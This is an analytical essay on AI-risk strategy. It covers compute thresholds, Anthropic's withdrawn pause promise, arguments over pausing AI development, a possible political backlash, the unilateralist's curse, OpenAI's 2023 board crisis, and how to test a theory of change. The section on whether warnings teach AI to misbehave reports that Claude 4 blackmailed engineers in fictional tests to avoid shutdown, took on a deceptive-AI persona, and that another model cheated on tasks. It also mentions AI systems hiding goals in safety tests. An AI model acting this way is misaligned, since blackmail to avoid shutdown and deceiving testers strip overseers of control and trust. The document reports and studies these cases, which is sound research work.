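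The link with the rival's last choice is the stronger of the two exploratory results. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% to 70% of the time after the rival did. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much less certain. It was statistically significant in only one of the four main models that included race position, and barely so (*p* = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

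Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking. Each player also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would harm other people. And the players could see exactly what their rivals had done, which American officials in 1957 could not. To test whether mistaken beliefs start races, researchers could falsely tell some players that a cautious rival had just chosen Unsafe, and see whether both players were still taking risks several rounds later.

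## Thresholds, pledges and pauses: when the assumptions behind a rule fail

People who write rules to restrain AI development also act on strategic views. Lawmakers have to single out dangerous models before anyone knows which ones are dangerous. A company that promises to stop has to guess what its rivals will do, and campaigners for a pause have to guess what would happen when it ended.

### Counting operations

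In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set a lower threshold of 10²⁵. A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the EU threshold.

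Both rules assume that training computation is a good guide to danger. The assumption rests on the scaling laws that OpenAI's safety researchers published in 2020, and on the idea that a more capable model can do more harm. Developers can also estimate this computation before training starts, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a 2025 article, calls compute thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to choose which models deserve tests and monitoring.

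Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that no government had justified its number, and that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, occur in models far below either threshold. She also listed small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. At the time, Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in how governments regulate models.

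Her comparison is about size, and a small model can use a lot of computation if its developer trains it on enough text. But by a rough estimate, her example also holds for computation. Using the token counts that the developers published (15 trillion for Llama and 3.5 trillion for Falcon), Llama took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴, so the better model used about a fifth as much. Still, both figures are below 10²⁵, so they don't show that the most dangerous models will be below 10²⁵ too. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* grants that small models sometimes outperform larger ones, but points out that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training computation.

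That link can weaken in several ways. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. In a little over two years, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would match one that takes 10²⁶ today. Developers can also use distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but stays under the European threshold. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

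The most awkward problem is computation that a model spends while answering. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for it:

effective training computation = actual training computation × (increase in answering computation)^0.7

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations falls well under both thresholds. If its users spend 10,000 times as much computation on each answer, it performs like a model trained with 10²⁴ × 10^2.8, or nearly 10²⁷, operations. Reaching the equivalent of 10²⁵ would take only about 27 times as much computation per answer. Ord warns that many techniques stop helping beyond some point, and that extra computation helps most with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. But he notes that OpenAI had already shown a model, o3, that made use of 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning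 model.

Regulators could also count the computation a model uses to answer, but then the same model would be legal for one user and restricted for another. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear.

A fixed threshold will also cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. An office that can examine 20 models a year would then need another way to choose among them. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, and a risk index based on several measures. This would keep the number manageable, but if most new models became dangerous, a fixed percentage would leave many of them out.

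The American federal threshold ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order as part of a wider change of policy. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers. In the EU, a model above 10²⁵ is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", but officials can also classify a model by other means. Fenwick points to a clause that mentions indicators and benchmarks, so a distilled model could still come under the stricter rules if officials noticed it.

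A training compute threshold is easiest to defend as a rough filter for deciding which models to examine first. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, and small companies mostly escape the rules. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call the thresholds one tool among many and think it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better, because regulators can use both. The assumption that training compute alone separates safe models from dangerous ones is poorly supported. A regulator who uses the threshold only as a first filter needs a much weaker assumption, but also needs good tests of what models can do.

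### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic tried to build a rule on such tests. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, said that a model would need stricter safeguards once it reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready, the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

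On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy and dropped the promise. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) compared its original theory of change with what had happened:

| What Anthropic hoped for | What it reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would push its own staff to build safeguards | Staff built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 |
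| Rivals would adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and some governments now require such documents |
| Reaching a threshold would create agreement about the danger | Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold |
| Governments would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone | Government action was slow, and the US federal government gave priority to competitiveness and growth |

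The third row also shows a problem for regulators who want to base thresholds on capability instead of computation. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study ends.

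The main reason for the change was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the promise based on a forecast.

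In Gan's race model, a lab that slows down alone still reduces the risk somewhat. But the labs in that model are equally careful, whereas Anthropic's case against slowing down alone depends on its being more careful than the rivals that would overtake it. That may be true, but it is also convenient for Anthropic to believe.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it whenever a rival passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if others did not match them, but now it starts from weaker ones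 that it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Critics reply that employees had described the promise as much firmer than that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger telling a doubter that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the doubter must not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz adds that people had made major life decisions based on an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy.

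Even Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. His complaint is that a company that breaks a promise should face consequences, even if keeping it would have been worse. Hubinger still maintains that he was describing where the lines were and did not say they would never move.

If the critics are right, the promise may have backfired before anyone broke it. Someone who expects a company to stop at the dangerous point has less reason to oppose it, refuse a job there or press for a law. The evidence for this is a few recollections, and nobody has measured how many people relied on the promise.

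By Williams and Freund's count, 11 other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Rivals copied the part that was easy for each of them, publishing thresholds and describing safeguards, but Anthropic could not count on them to accept a long halt. Some people had foreseen this. An early supporter of such policies argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation. Anyone who relied on the policy to slow or halt development was therefore more confident than the evidence warranted, even at the time.

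Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They thought a real pause had always been unlikely. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because the consequences of admitting it would have been so damaging. The company kept its existing safeguards and now has to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. But Anthropic still largely evaluates itself, and other companies may cite its example to justify weakening their own promises without publishing more. Williams and Freund also conclude that if the problem is that no company can stop alone, as Anthropic reasons, then Anthropic should push harder for laws that would stop them all.

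Mowshowitz suggests the simpler remedy of stating the condition openly. A company could promise to pause if named rivals do the same and outsiders can verify it. The new policy contains some such commitments. A company gives up little by making them if its rivals refuse, and rivals can no longer use the excuse that they would be stopping alone.

### Would a pause make things worse?

In March 2023 an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nora Belrose, who worked on interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, replied later that year that a pause would backfire. McLean, who interviewed her, summarises three reasons: alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models, progress would be more likely to jump when the pause ended, and capabilities research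 would move to places with looser rules.

The first reason has the most support. Hubinger told McLean that good experiments had become much easier because the models were smarter. If developers had stopped at GPT-4 in 2023 and never resumed, researchers could not have studied the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Supporters of a pause can answer that researchers still understand existing models poorly, so they would have plenty to do. They can also argue that if research on capable models is valuable, people should want more time with each generation before the next one arrives, and a pause would provide it. So Belrose's point is a stronger argument against an early pause than against a late one.

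The jump in Belrose's second objection would come partly from the hardware overhang that Christiano described. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power available to developers doubles every year, and that better methods also double what they can do with it each year. Effective computation then grows fourfold a year, so after a three-year pause on large training runs, the next model could use 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much effective computation as the last one. Without the pause, developers would have taken three smaller steps and could have found faults at each.

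A government could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually, for example by letting the largest permitted training run grow fourfold a year. Companies with idle data centres would lobby against that. But companies that expected the pause to last would buy fewer chips. With no growth in hardware, the jump after three years would be eightfold. Belrose's second objection is therefore strongest against a short or uncertain pause, in which companies keep building while they wait.

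Her third objection is about who takes part. Ben Cottier, another of McLean's interviewees, favoured regulation but conceded that it could slow careful countries more than reckless ones. David Krueger warned that a law fails if people regard it as illegitimate, and gave the example of speed limits, which most drivers break a little. Many advocates, including MIRI, therefore want an international agreement with inspections. Inspectors could watch large data centres, but Ord points out that companies can spread the computation used to answer queries across many sites. If progress depends less on single enormous training runs, a pause becomes harder to verify for the same reason that compute thresholds become less accurate.

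By 2026 some heads of AI companies wanted AI development to slow down. In September Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Altman agreed with him and that Anthropic had committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators. Amodei's position was consistent with the reason Anthropic had given seven months earlier for withdrawing its promise, which was that it would slow down only if others did too.

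A coordinated slowdown answers the third objection better than a pause by one company or country would. It also answers the first two better than a complete stop, since researchers would keep getting new models and the steps between them would stay small. But it works only if everyone keeps to it. The researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that in 2024 voluntary slowdowns could have led to an international agreement, but that they no longer can and racing is now the right move. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause.

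OpenAI's eleven-day halt in September 2026 was far too short to test any of Belrose's predictions, so her view remains disputed. Whether she is right depends heavily on the kind of pause.

### Did safety advocates provoke a backlash?

A campaign for any of these rules could also fail by turning politicians against the cause. The best-known version of this criticism is Ngo's claim that AI governance sided with the Democrats and alienated Trump's supporters. His claim covers both what happened and why.

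American federal policy turned against safety rules. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also suggested that large companies ask for safety regulation because it benefits them. Anthropic gives an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for changing its policy.

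The evidence that safety advocates caused the change is much weaker. The platform said that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". The second phrase fits the dispute over bias and political speech in chatbots at least as well as it fits any argument about extinction. The administration also loosened rules on cryptocurrencies and pollution, where AI safety advocates had played no part. Industry lobbying, competition with China and hostility to anything Biden had signed could each have caused the change.

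Ngo gave McLean a broader explanation for mistrust of the field. He thought AI safety looked too much like a bid for power because its members raised a lot of money, sought influence in companies and governments, favoured people who shared their concerns when giving out jobs and grants, and kept information secret. An outsider cannot easily tell whether such people want safety or control. This is a plausible reason for suspicion, and Vance gave a similar one in his remark about large companies. But Ngo did not show that such suspicion changed any official's vote.

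Some later events fit poorly with a lasting backlash. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although many senators were concerned about children and artists rather than superintelligence. California and New York passed laws that require leading developers to publish safety frameworks, but both states have Democratic governors, so those laws are not evidence against Ngo's claim about party politics. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a better counterexample, even though it is voluntary.

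The hostility is well documented, but the charge that advocates provoked it so far rests only on a plausible mechanism. Researchers could test it by asking officials and their staff when they first heard about AI safety and from whom, and by comparing Republicans who had dealt with advocates before 2024 with similar ones who had not. Advocates can seek allies in both parties without waiting for the answer, because that would help even if the charge is false.

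McLean's interviewees also disagreed about tone. Four worried that some advocates pushed views that were too extreme or strange. Krueger thought people in the field were too afraid of sensational language, and that a phrase like "AI might take over" gets attention and states the concern clearly. Neither side offered evidence of how politicians respond.

### The case from normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policies built on fear of superintelligence reduce resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They mainly mean measures that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, bans on openly available models and export controls. If only a few companies may build advanced systems, everyone else depends on them, and a single flaw can affect everyone.

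Suppose 1,000 hospitals are split equally among the available AI models, and each model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, independently of the others. On average, 50 hospitals will have a flawed model, however many models there are. But the chance that at least half the hospitals have a flawed model is nearly 10% with two models and less than one in ten million with 20.

Variety among developers of powerful systems protects against failures that people can contain, but each additional developer raises the risk of a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the total risk is about 2% with two developers and about 18% with 20.

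Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will pose dangers of the second kind in the way superintelligence theorists imagine. They also think the best defences usually lie outside the model. For example, email providers can filter fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Supporters of restrictions reply that no such filter exists for a new pathogen, and that hospitals and power companies may take years to repair weaknesses that a capable AI system can find in a day.

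OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, for example, keep its cyber abilities from attackers, but also from any defender OpenAI has not approved. If comparable models soon become freely available, those defenders will have lost time they could have spent fixing their systems. If no such model appears for several years, the restrictions could give trusted defenders a useful head start.

The objection is much weaker against most of the rules in this section. A law that requires large developers to test their models and report accidents does not stop a small company from entering the market, and a compute threshold exempts most small companies by design. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to monitor how AI is used and where it fails. A policymaker who cannot decide between the two views can start with reporting, better defences against cyberattacks and protection for employees who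 disclose dangers, since none of these requires a forecast of superintelligence. Licences and bans are harder to justify without such a forecast, because their drawbacks are immediate and their main benefit depends on the danger being real.

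## Warnings and lone actions that can increase the danger

Advocates usually address their warnings to officials and companies, but they cannot control who else hears them. A warning can give someone the idea of doing what it describes, even if it contains no instructions.

### Drawing attention to a weapon

After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison of The Wall Street Journal bought two computers in Kabul. The seller said they had been stolen from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. One file was a message to Atef from Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, dated 15 April 1999.

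Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them", having warned again and again that people could make them simply, from materials that are easy to get (translation in Combating Terrorism Center, 2010). He and Atef started a weapons programme the next month.

His account may overstate the influence of the warnings. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* notes that al-Qaeda had set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, so its leaders already had some interest in these weapons. The message is good evidence that the warnings encouraged them, but weaker evidence that they would never have pursued such weapons otherwise.

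The experts who voiced these concerns wanted governments to prepare, and the benefit of that preparation counts too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups will attempt an attack and each has a 5% chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. A public warning leads governments to improve their defences, which cuts each group's chance to 3%. If the warning also attracts one more group, the expected number falls to 0.09, and the warning was worthwhile. If it attracts two, the expected number rises to 0.12.

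People can often get most of the benefit of a warning at less risk, for example by briefing officials privately or by leaving out how easy an attack would be. Keeping quiet achieves little once a danger is widely known. Warnings about superintelligence can also inspire people to build it, as the founding of the AI companies suggests.

### Do warnings teach AI to misbehave?

Warnings about AI may also influence AI systems themselves. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. Later training turns the model into a helpful assistant. If most of the pretraining text about AI describes systems that lie or resist being switched off, a model might behave the same way when told it is an AI. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment.

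During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own studies, probably because its training data included published transcripts from that study. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports this case, but it also quotes Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the hypothesis that AI models can learn misbehaviour from texts about it, as calling the idea "pretty hypothetical". Turner finds it suspicious that so much of the misbehaviour researchers see matches earlier predictions. But the predictions may have been right, or researchers may look only for what they expect.

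In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying the text about AI. One model received ordinary internet text, and for another the team filtered out most documents about AI. Other models received ordinary text plus artificial articles and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either badly or well. The team added these documents either throughout training, where they made up about 1% of the data, or only in a short final stage.

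The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to its own. The team had written matching training documents for 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action on these:

| Text about AI in the training data | Before later training | After later training |
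|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 35% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 31% |
| Extra bad behaviour, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Extra bad behaviour, at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Extra good behaviour, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Extra good behaviour, at the end | 1% | 15% |

On the questions without matching documents, adding extra good behaviour throughout cut the rate measured before later training from 40% to 6%. Adding extra bad behaviour throughout did not change the rate on these questions, but adding it at the end raised the rate to 68%.

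The third row of the table doesn't fit the hypothesis well. The model that received stories of bad AI throughout behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove later. Essays and news articles about AI risk are probably scattered through a company's training data, so their effect may be closer to the result in this row than to the one below it, where the exposure came at the end and the bad behaviour persisted.

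The ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect confusion. It favoured one answer position more than the other models did, and a model that answered at random or always picked the first option would score 50%. Random answers cannot explain the 74% or the 9%. The filter removed discussion of AI in general, so we cannot tell from the fall to 31% what effect warnings in particular have.

These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and they only answered questions with two options. The team could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance, and its later training left out methods that leading companies use. The team also wrote thousands of documents for each question, and the documents added throughout training were together roughly as long as two million 2,000-word essays.

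Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4, a commercial model, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. It concludes that the model's safety training had covered conversations but not work with tools, so in the tests the model fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the company's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In the team's experiments, gains of this kind lasted through later training.

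So better text can improve a model's behaviour. But the team did not retrain Claude without the science fiction, which would have directly tested whether those stories caused the blackmail. Anthropic still publicly named "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the primary cause, according to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*.

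### Should people stop writing about AI risk?

*Consider keeping your threat models private* argues that public descriptions of how AI might cause harm could make that harm more likely. It relies on an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which a model trained on documents about AI systems that cheat on their tasks became more likely to cheat.

The AI Futures Project disagrees. It wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about misaligned AI on which Tice and colleagues based some of their test questions. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that later training removed most of the cheating in that experiment and generally influences a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does. It also argues that any single text makes a negligible difference. If the effect turns out to be serious, the project wants companies to clean their training data,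 because nobody could stop the whole world from discussing AI.

The first of these arguments looks weaker now. Both Tice's and Kutasov's teams found effects that lasted through later training, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal patterns linked to character traits form early in pretraining and still affect the finished model. The other two arguments are still strong. The experiments give no evidence that one more essay would matter, and companies can add stories of good behaviour to the training data with only a small loss of ability. In Tice's models, this lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. If people stopped discussing the danger, they would lose the benefits of public debate and remove very little from the training data.

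The case for restricting some technical material is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood told Transformer that a model without access to discussions of security measures would have to work out how to get round them itself, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposed it. Researchers can publish their conclusions openly but keep the programs that collect training data away from long transcripts of misbehaving models and details of how monitoring works.

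### The unilateralist's curse

Often several people know the same dangerous fact, and any one of them can publish it, just as any one of several funders can pay for a harmful project. If nine people decide against publishing and the tenth goes ahead, the fact becomes public despite the others' caution.

Suppose *N* people could each take some harmful action, and each has a probability *p* of mistakenly judging it to be good. One person holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one acts is

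*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* at 10%, the chance is 10% for one person, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, stress that nobody in this model has to be selfish or biased. In a larger group, the average judgement tends to be more accurate, but the most optimistic judgement, which determines whether anyone acts, is further from the truth.

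If all twenty people had taken their view from the same source instead of forming it independently, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance would stay at 10%.

The curse also applies when any one member can block something good. If ten countries must all agree to a useful treaty, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful, the treaty fails 65% of the time. A pause in AI development that needs every leading company to take part has the same weakness, even if all of them mean well.

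Bostrom and his co-authors give an example from nuclear physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, who later resigned from the Manhattan Project, realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He first decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he told colleagues, which set off the British bomb programme. Other physicists may have kept the same secret, but any one of them could reveal it.

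They propose three kinds of remedy:

- People who could act can share their evidence and reasoning first. This may be impossible if they don't know who the others are, or if the evidence is itself the dangerous information.
- Each person can demand a larger expected benefit before acting, because acting alone probably means being the most optimistic. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. One of four should act only if it is larger than the typical error in such estimates.
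- People can keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can act only if they think most of the others would approve.

Even a weak version of the third remedy helps. If each of ten people needs one other to agree before acting, the chance of the harmful action falls from 65% to 26%. In 1974, a large group of biologists went further and agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

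Deferring to the group can also suppress justified dissent. Suppose an action would be good but is so unpopular that each of ten people has only a 20% chance of recognizing that it is good. If each decides alone, the chance that someone acts is 89%. If they need a majority to act, the chance is about 0.6%. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them.

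Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this against them. But they argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have made extra defiance useful. They also suggest that a vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. Including outsiders matters for AI, because a vote among the leading companies would leave out everyone who thought starting such a company was too dangerous.

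Some of the disagreement goes away if people distinguish between kinds of action. Publishing a way to make a weapon is irreversible and can harm people who had no say, so there is a strong case for consulting others first. An employee's report of a hidden fault to a regulator is less risky because the regulator can still decide that the complaint is wrong, and colleagues who want to hide the fault should not be able to veto the report.

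### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six board members of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The four had the legal authority to dismiss him and had agreed among themselves, so this was not a simple case of the unilateralist's curse. But they acted without consulting most of the people whose cooperation they would need.

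OpenAI announced that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors also appealed to the company's mission, saying its structure was meant to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity, according to IT World Canada's *Altman out at OpenAI; Murati appointed interim CEO*.

That appeal led many people to assume that the dispute was about safety. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company after the dismissal, denied that the board had acted because of any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the speed of development. But Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are partly compatible,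 because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot supervise safety either, even if they don't object to any particular product.

The staff quickly turned against the board. The board had also removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay at the company. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reports that he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated risks from AI. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on the board.

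The directors' legal control of OpenAI turned out not to give them control of its work. The company depended on researchers who could leave together and on a partner with the money and computers to employ them. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. The directors could not count on concern about safety to divide the staff, as Madry's reported departure on the first day showed.

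The dismissal backfired as an attempt to hold Altman to account, because he got his job back and most of the directors who had challenged him left the board. It is much less clear that the dismissal raised the risk from AI. To show that it did, critics would need evidence that the old board would have restrained OpenAI more if it had left Altman in place.

The directors did not consult more widely because, according to Toner, they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. But they could have prepared a detailed explanation for employees and Microsoft in secret and released it with the announcement, when it was too late for Altman to prevent the vote.

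## How to test a strategic view before and during the work

People who work on AI risk can't wait for a catastrophe to learn whether they were right about it. They can still check much of their reasoning before they commit money or years to it, in roughly this order:

1. Write the threat model without references.
2. Write the theory of change link by link.
3. Ask who would do the work anyway.
4. Ask how the work could cause harm.
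5. Set in advance the result that would end it.
6. Have an opponent attack the plan.
7. Review the decision afterwards.

Suppose the team with the lie detector has a version that works on today's chatbots. The team now asks the foundation for $2 million over two years to build one for the next generation. All the numbers for this proposal are invented.

### Writing the reasoning down

The 2026 forum post about fellowships recommends starting with a blank page, because writers get stuck where they have been relying on borrowed assumptions. The team's leader writes that a company will train a system with a goal nobody intended, and that the system will lie about this in safety tests. She then gets stuck on why it would lie when it could give an evasive but strictly true answer, which her detector would not flag. She finds this gap in an afternoon, whereas her experiments might not have revealed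 it for a year.

It helps to write the threat model as a story with dates. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says people arguing about abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff" often talk past one another, and that some of the confusion clears up when each side tells a concrete story. The dates also let other people check the story later against what happened.

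The structure of a risk estimate can matter as much as the numbers in it. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of six conditions. Soares objected that this makes catastrophe look unlikely, since one could equally treat it as the default and list everything that must go right to prevent it. An entrant in an Open Philanthropy essay contest changed one assumption in a model like Carlsmith's, so that researchers might solve alignment either before or after a catastrophe would have happened. The estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7% without any new evidence about AI.

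For the theory of change, the team lists five links and gives each a 70% chance:

- The dangerous system hides its goal by saying things that it internally represents as false.
- The new detector catches this.
- The company runs the detector before release.
- Its managers hold the system back when the alarm goes off.
- Its engineers fix the fault, and don't just train the system until the alarm stops.

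If a plan depends on five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of succeeding, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A plan can therefore be likely to fail even when each step is likely to succeed.

These links are probably not independent, because the last three all depend on how seriously the company takes safety. Suppose there is an even chance that the company is careful, and each of the three links has a 95% chance of holding if it is and a 45% chance if it isn't. Each still has a 70% chance on average, but the probability that the whole chain holds is now 0.7² × (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.45³), or about 23%. Dependence can also lower the chain's probability, for instance if the companies with the most dangerous systems are also in the greatest hurry. The team can avoid the problem by estimating each link's probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones held,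 then multiplying the estimates.

A second route to the same result also raises the chance of success. If a government auditor could use the detector when the company won't, and that route also needs three further links that each have a 70% chance of holding, the chance that at least one route works is 0.7² × (1 − (1 − 0.7³)²), or about 28%. This is less than double the original 17%, partly because both routes fail if the detector does.

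The list also shows where more effort would help. If the managers' link really has a 20% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 5% chance. A perfect detector would increase that only to 7%, whereas raising the managers' link to 70% would increase it to 17%.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) object to requiring that every piece of research address a particular failure directly, because accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, including a weak safety culture, pressure to compete and the cost of adding safety features. A cheap detector might lead other developers to build similar checks into their systems, even if this company ignores its alarm. This is a fair objection to the 17%, but almost any team could claim that its project improves safety culture. A team that relies on an indirect effect should name a visible sign of it, such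 as the number of developers that run the detector a year later.

### Who else would do it, and what could go wrong

McLean asked his interviewees whether the work they favoured could backfire, often by asking whether it could speed up AI capabilities. He reports that many of them disliked the question. All useful safety research can contribute to capabilities in principle, so avoiding that risk entirely would mean doing none. Cotra offered a more usable distinction. She counted work as harmful if it adds raw power without helping people understand or control AI, and as good if it helps a lot with understanding and control, even if it also speeds up progress.

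The detector passes Cotra's test, but managers may trust it too much. Suppose the detector lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if all five links hold, for an expected reduction of about 0.67 points. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the managers drop better tests because they have the detector, which would add 3 points of risk, or 0.3 on average. The expected net reduction in risk is then about 0.37 points.

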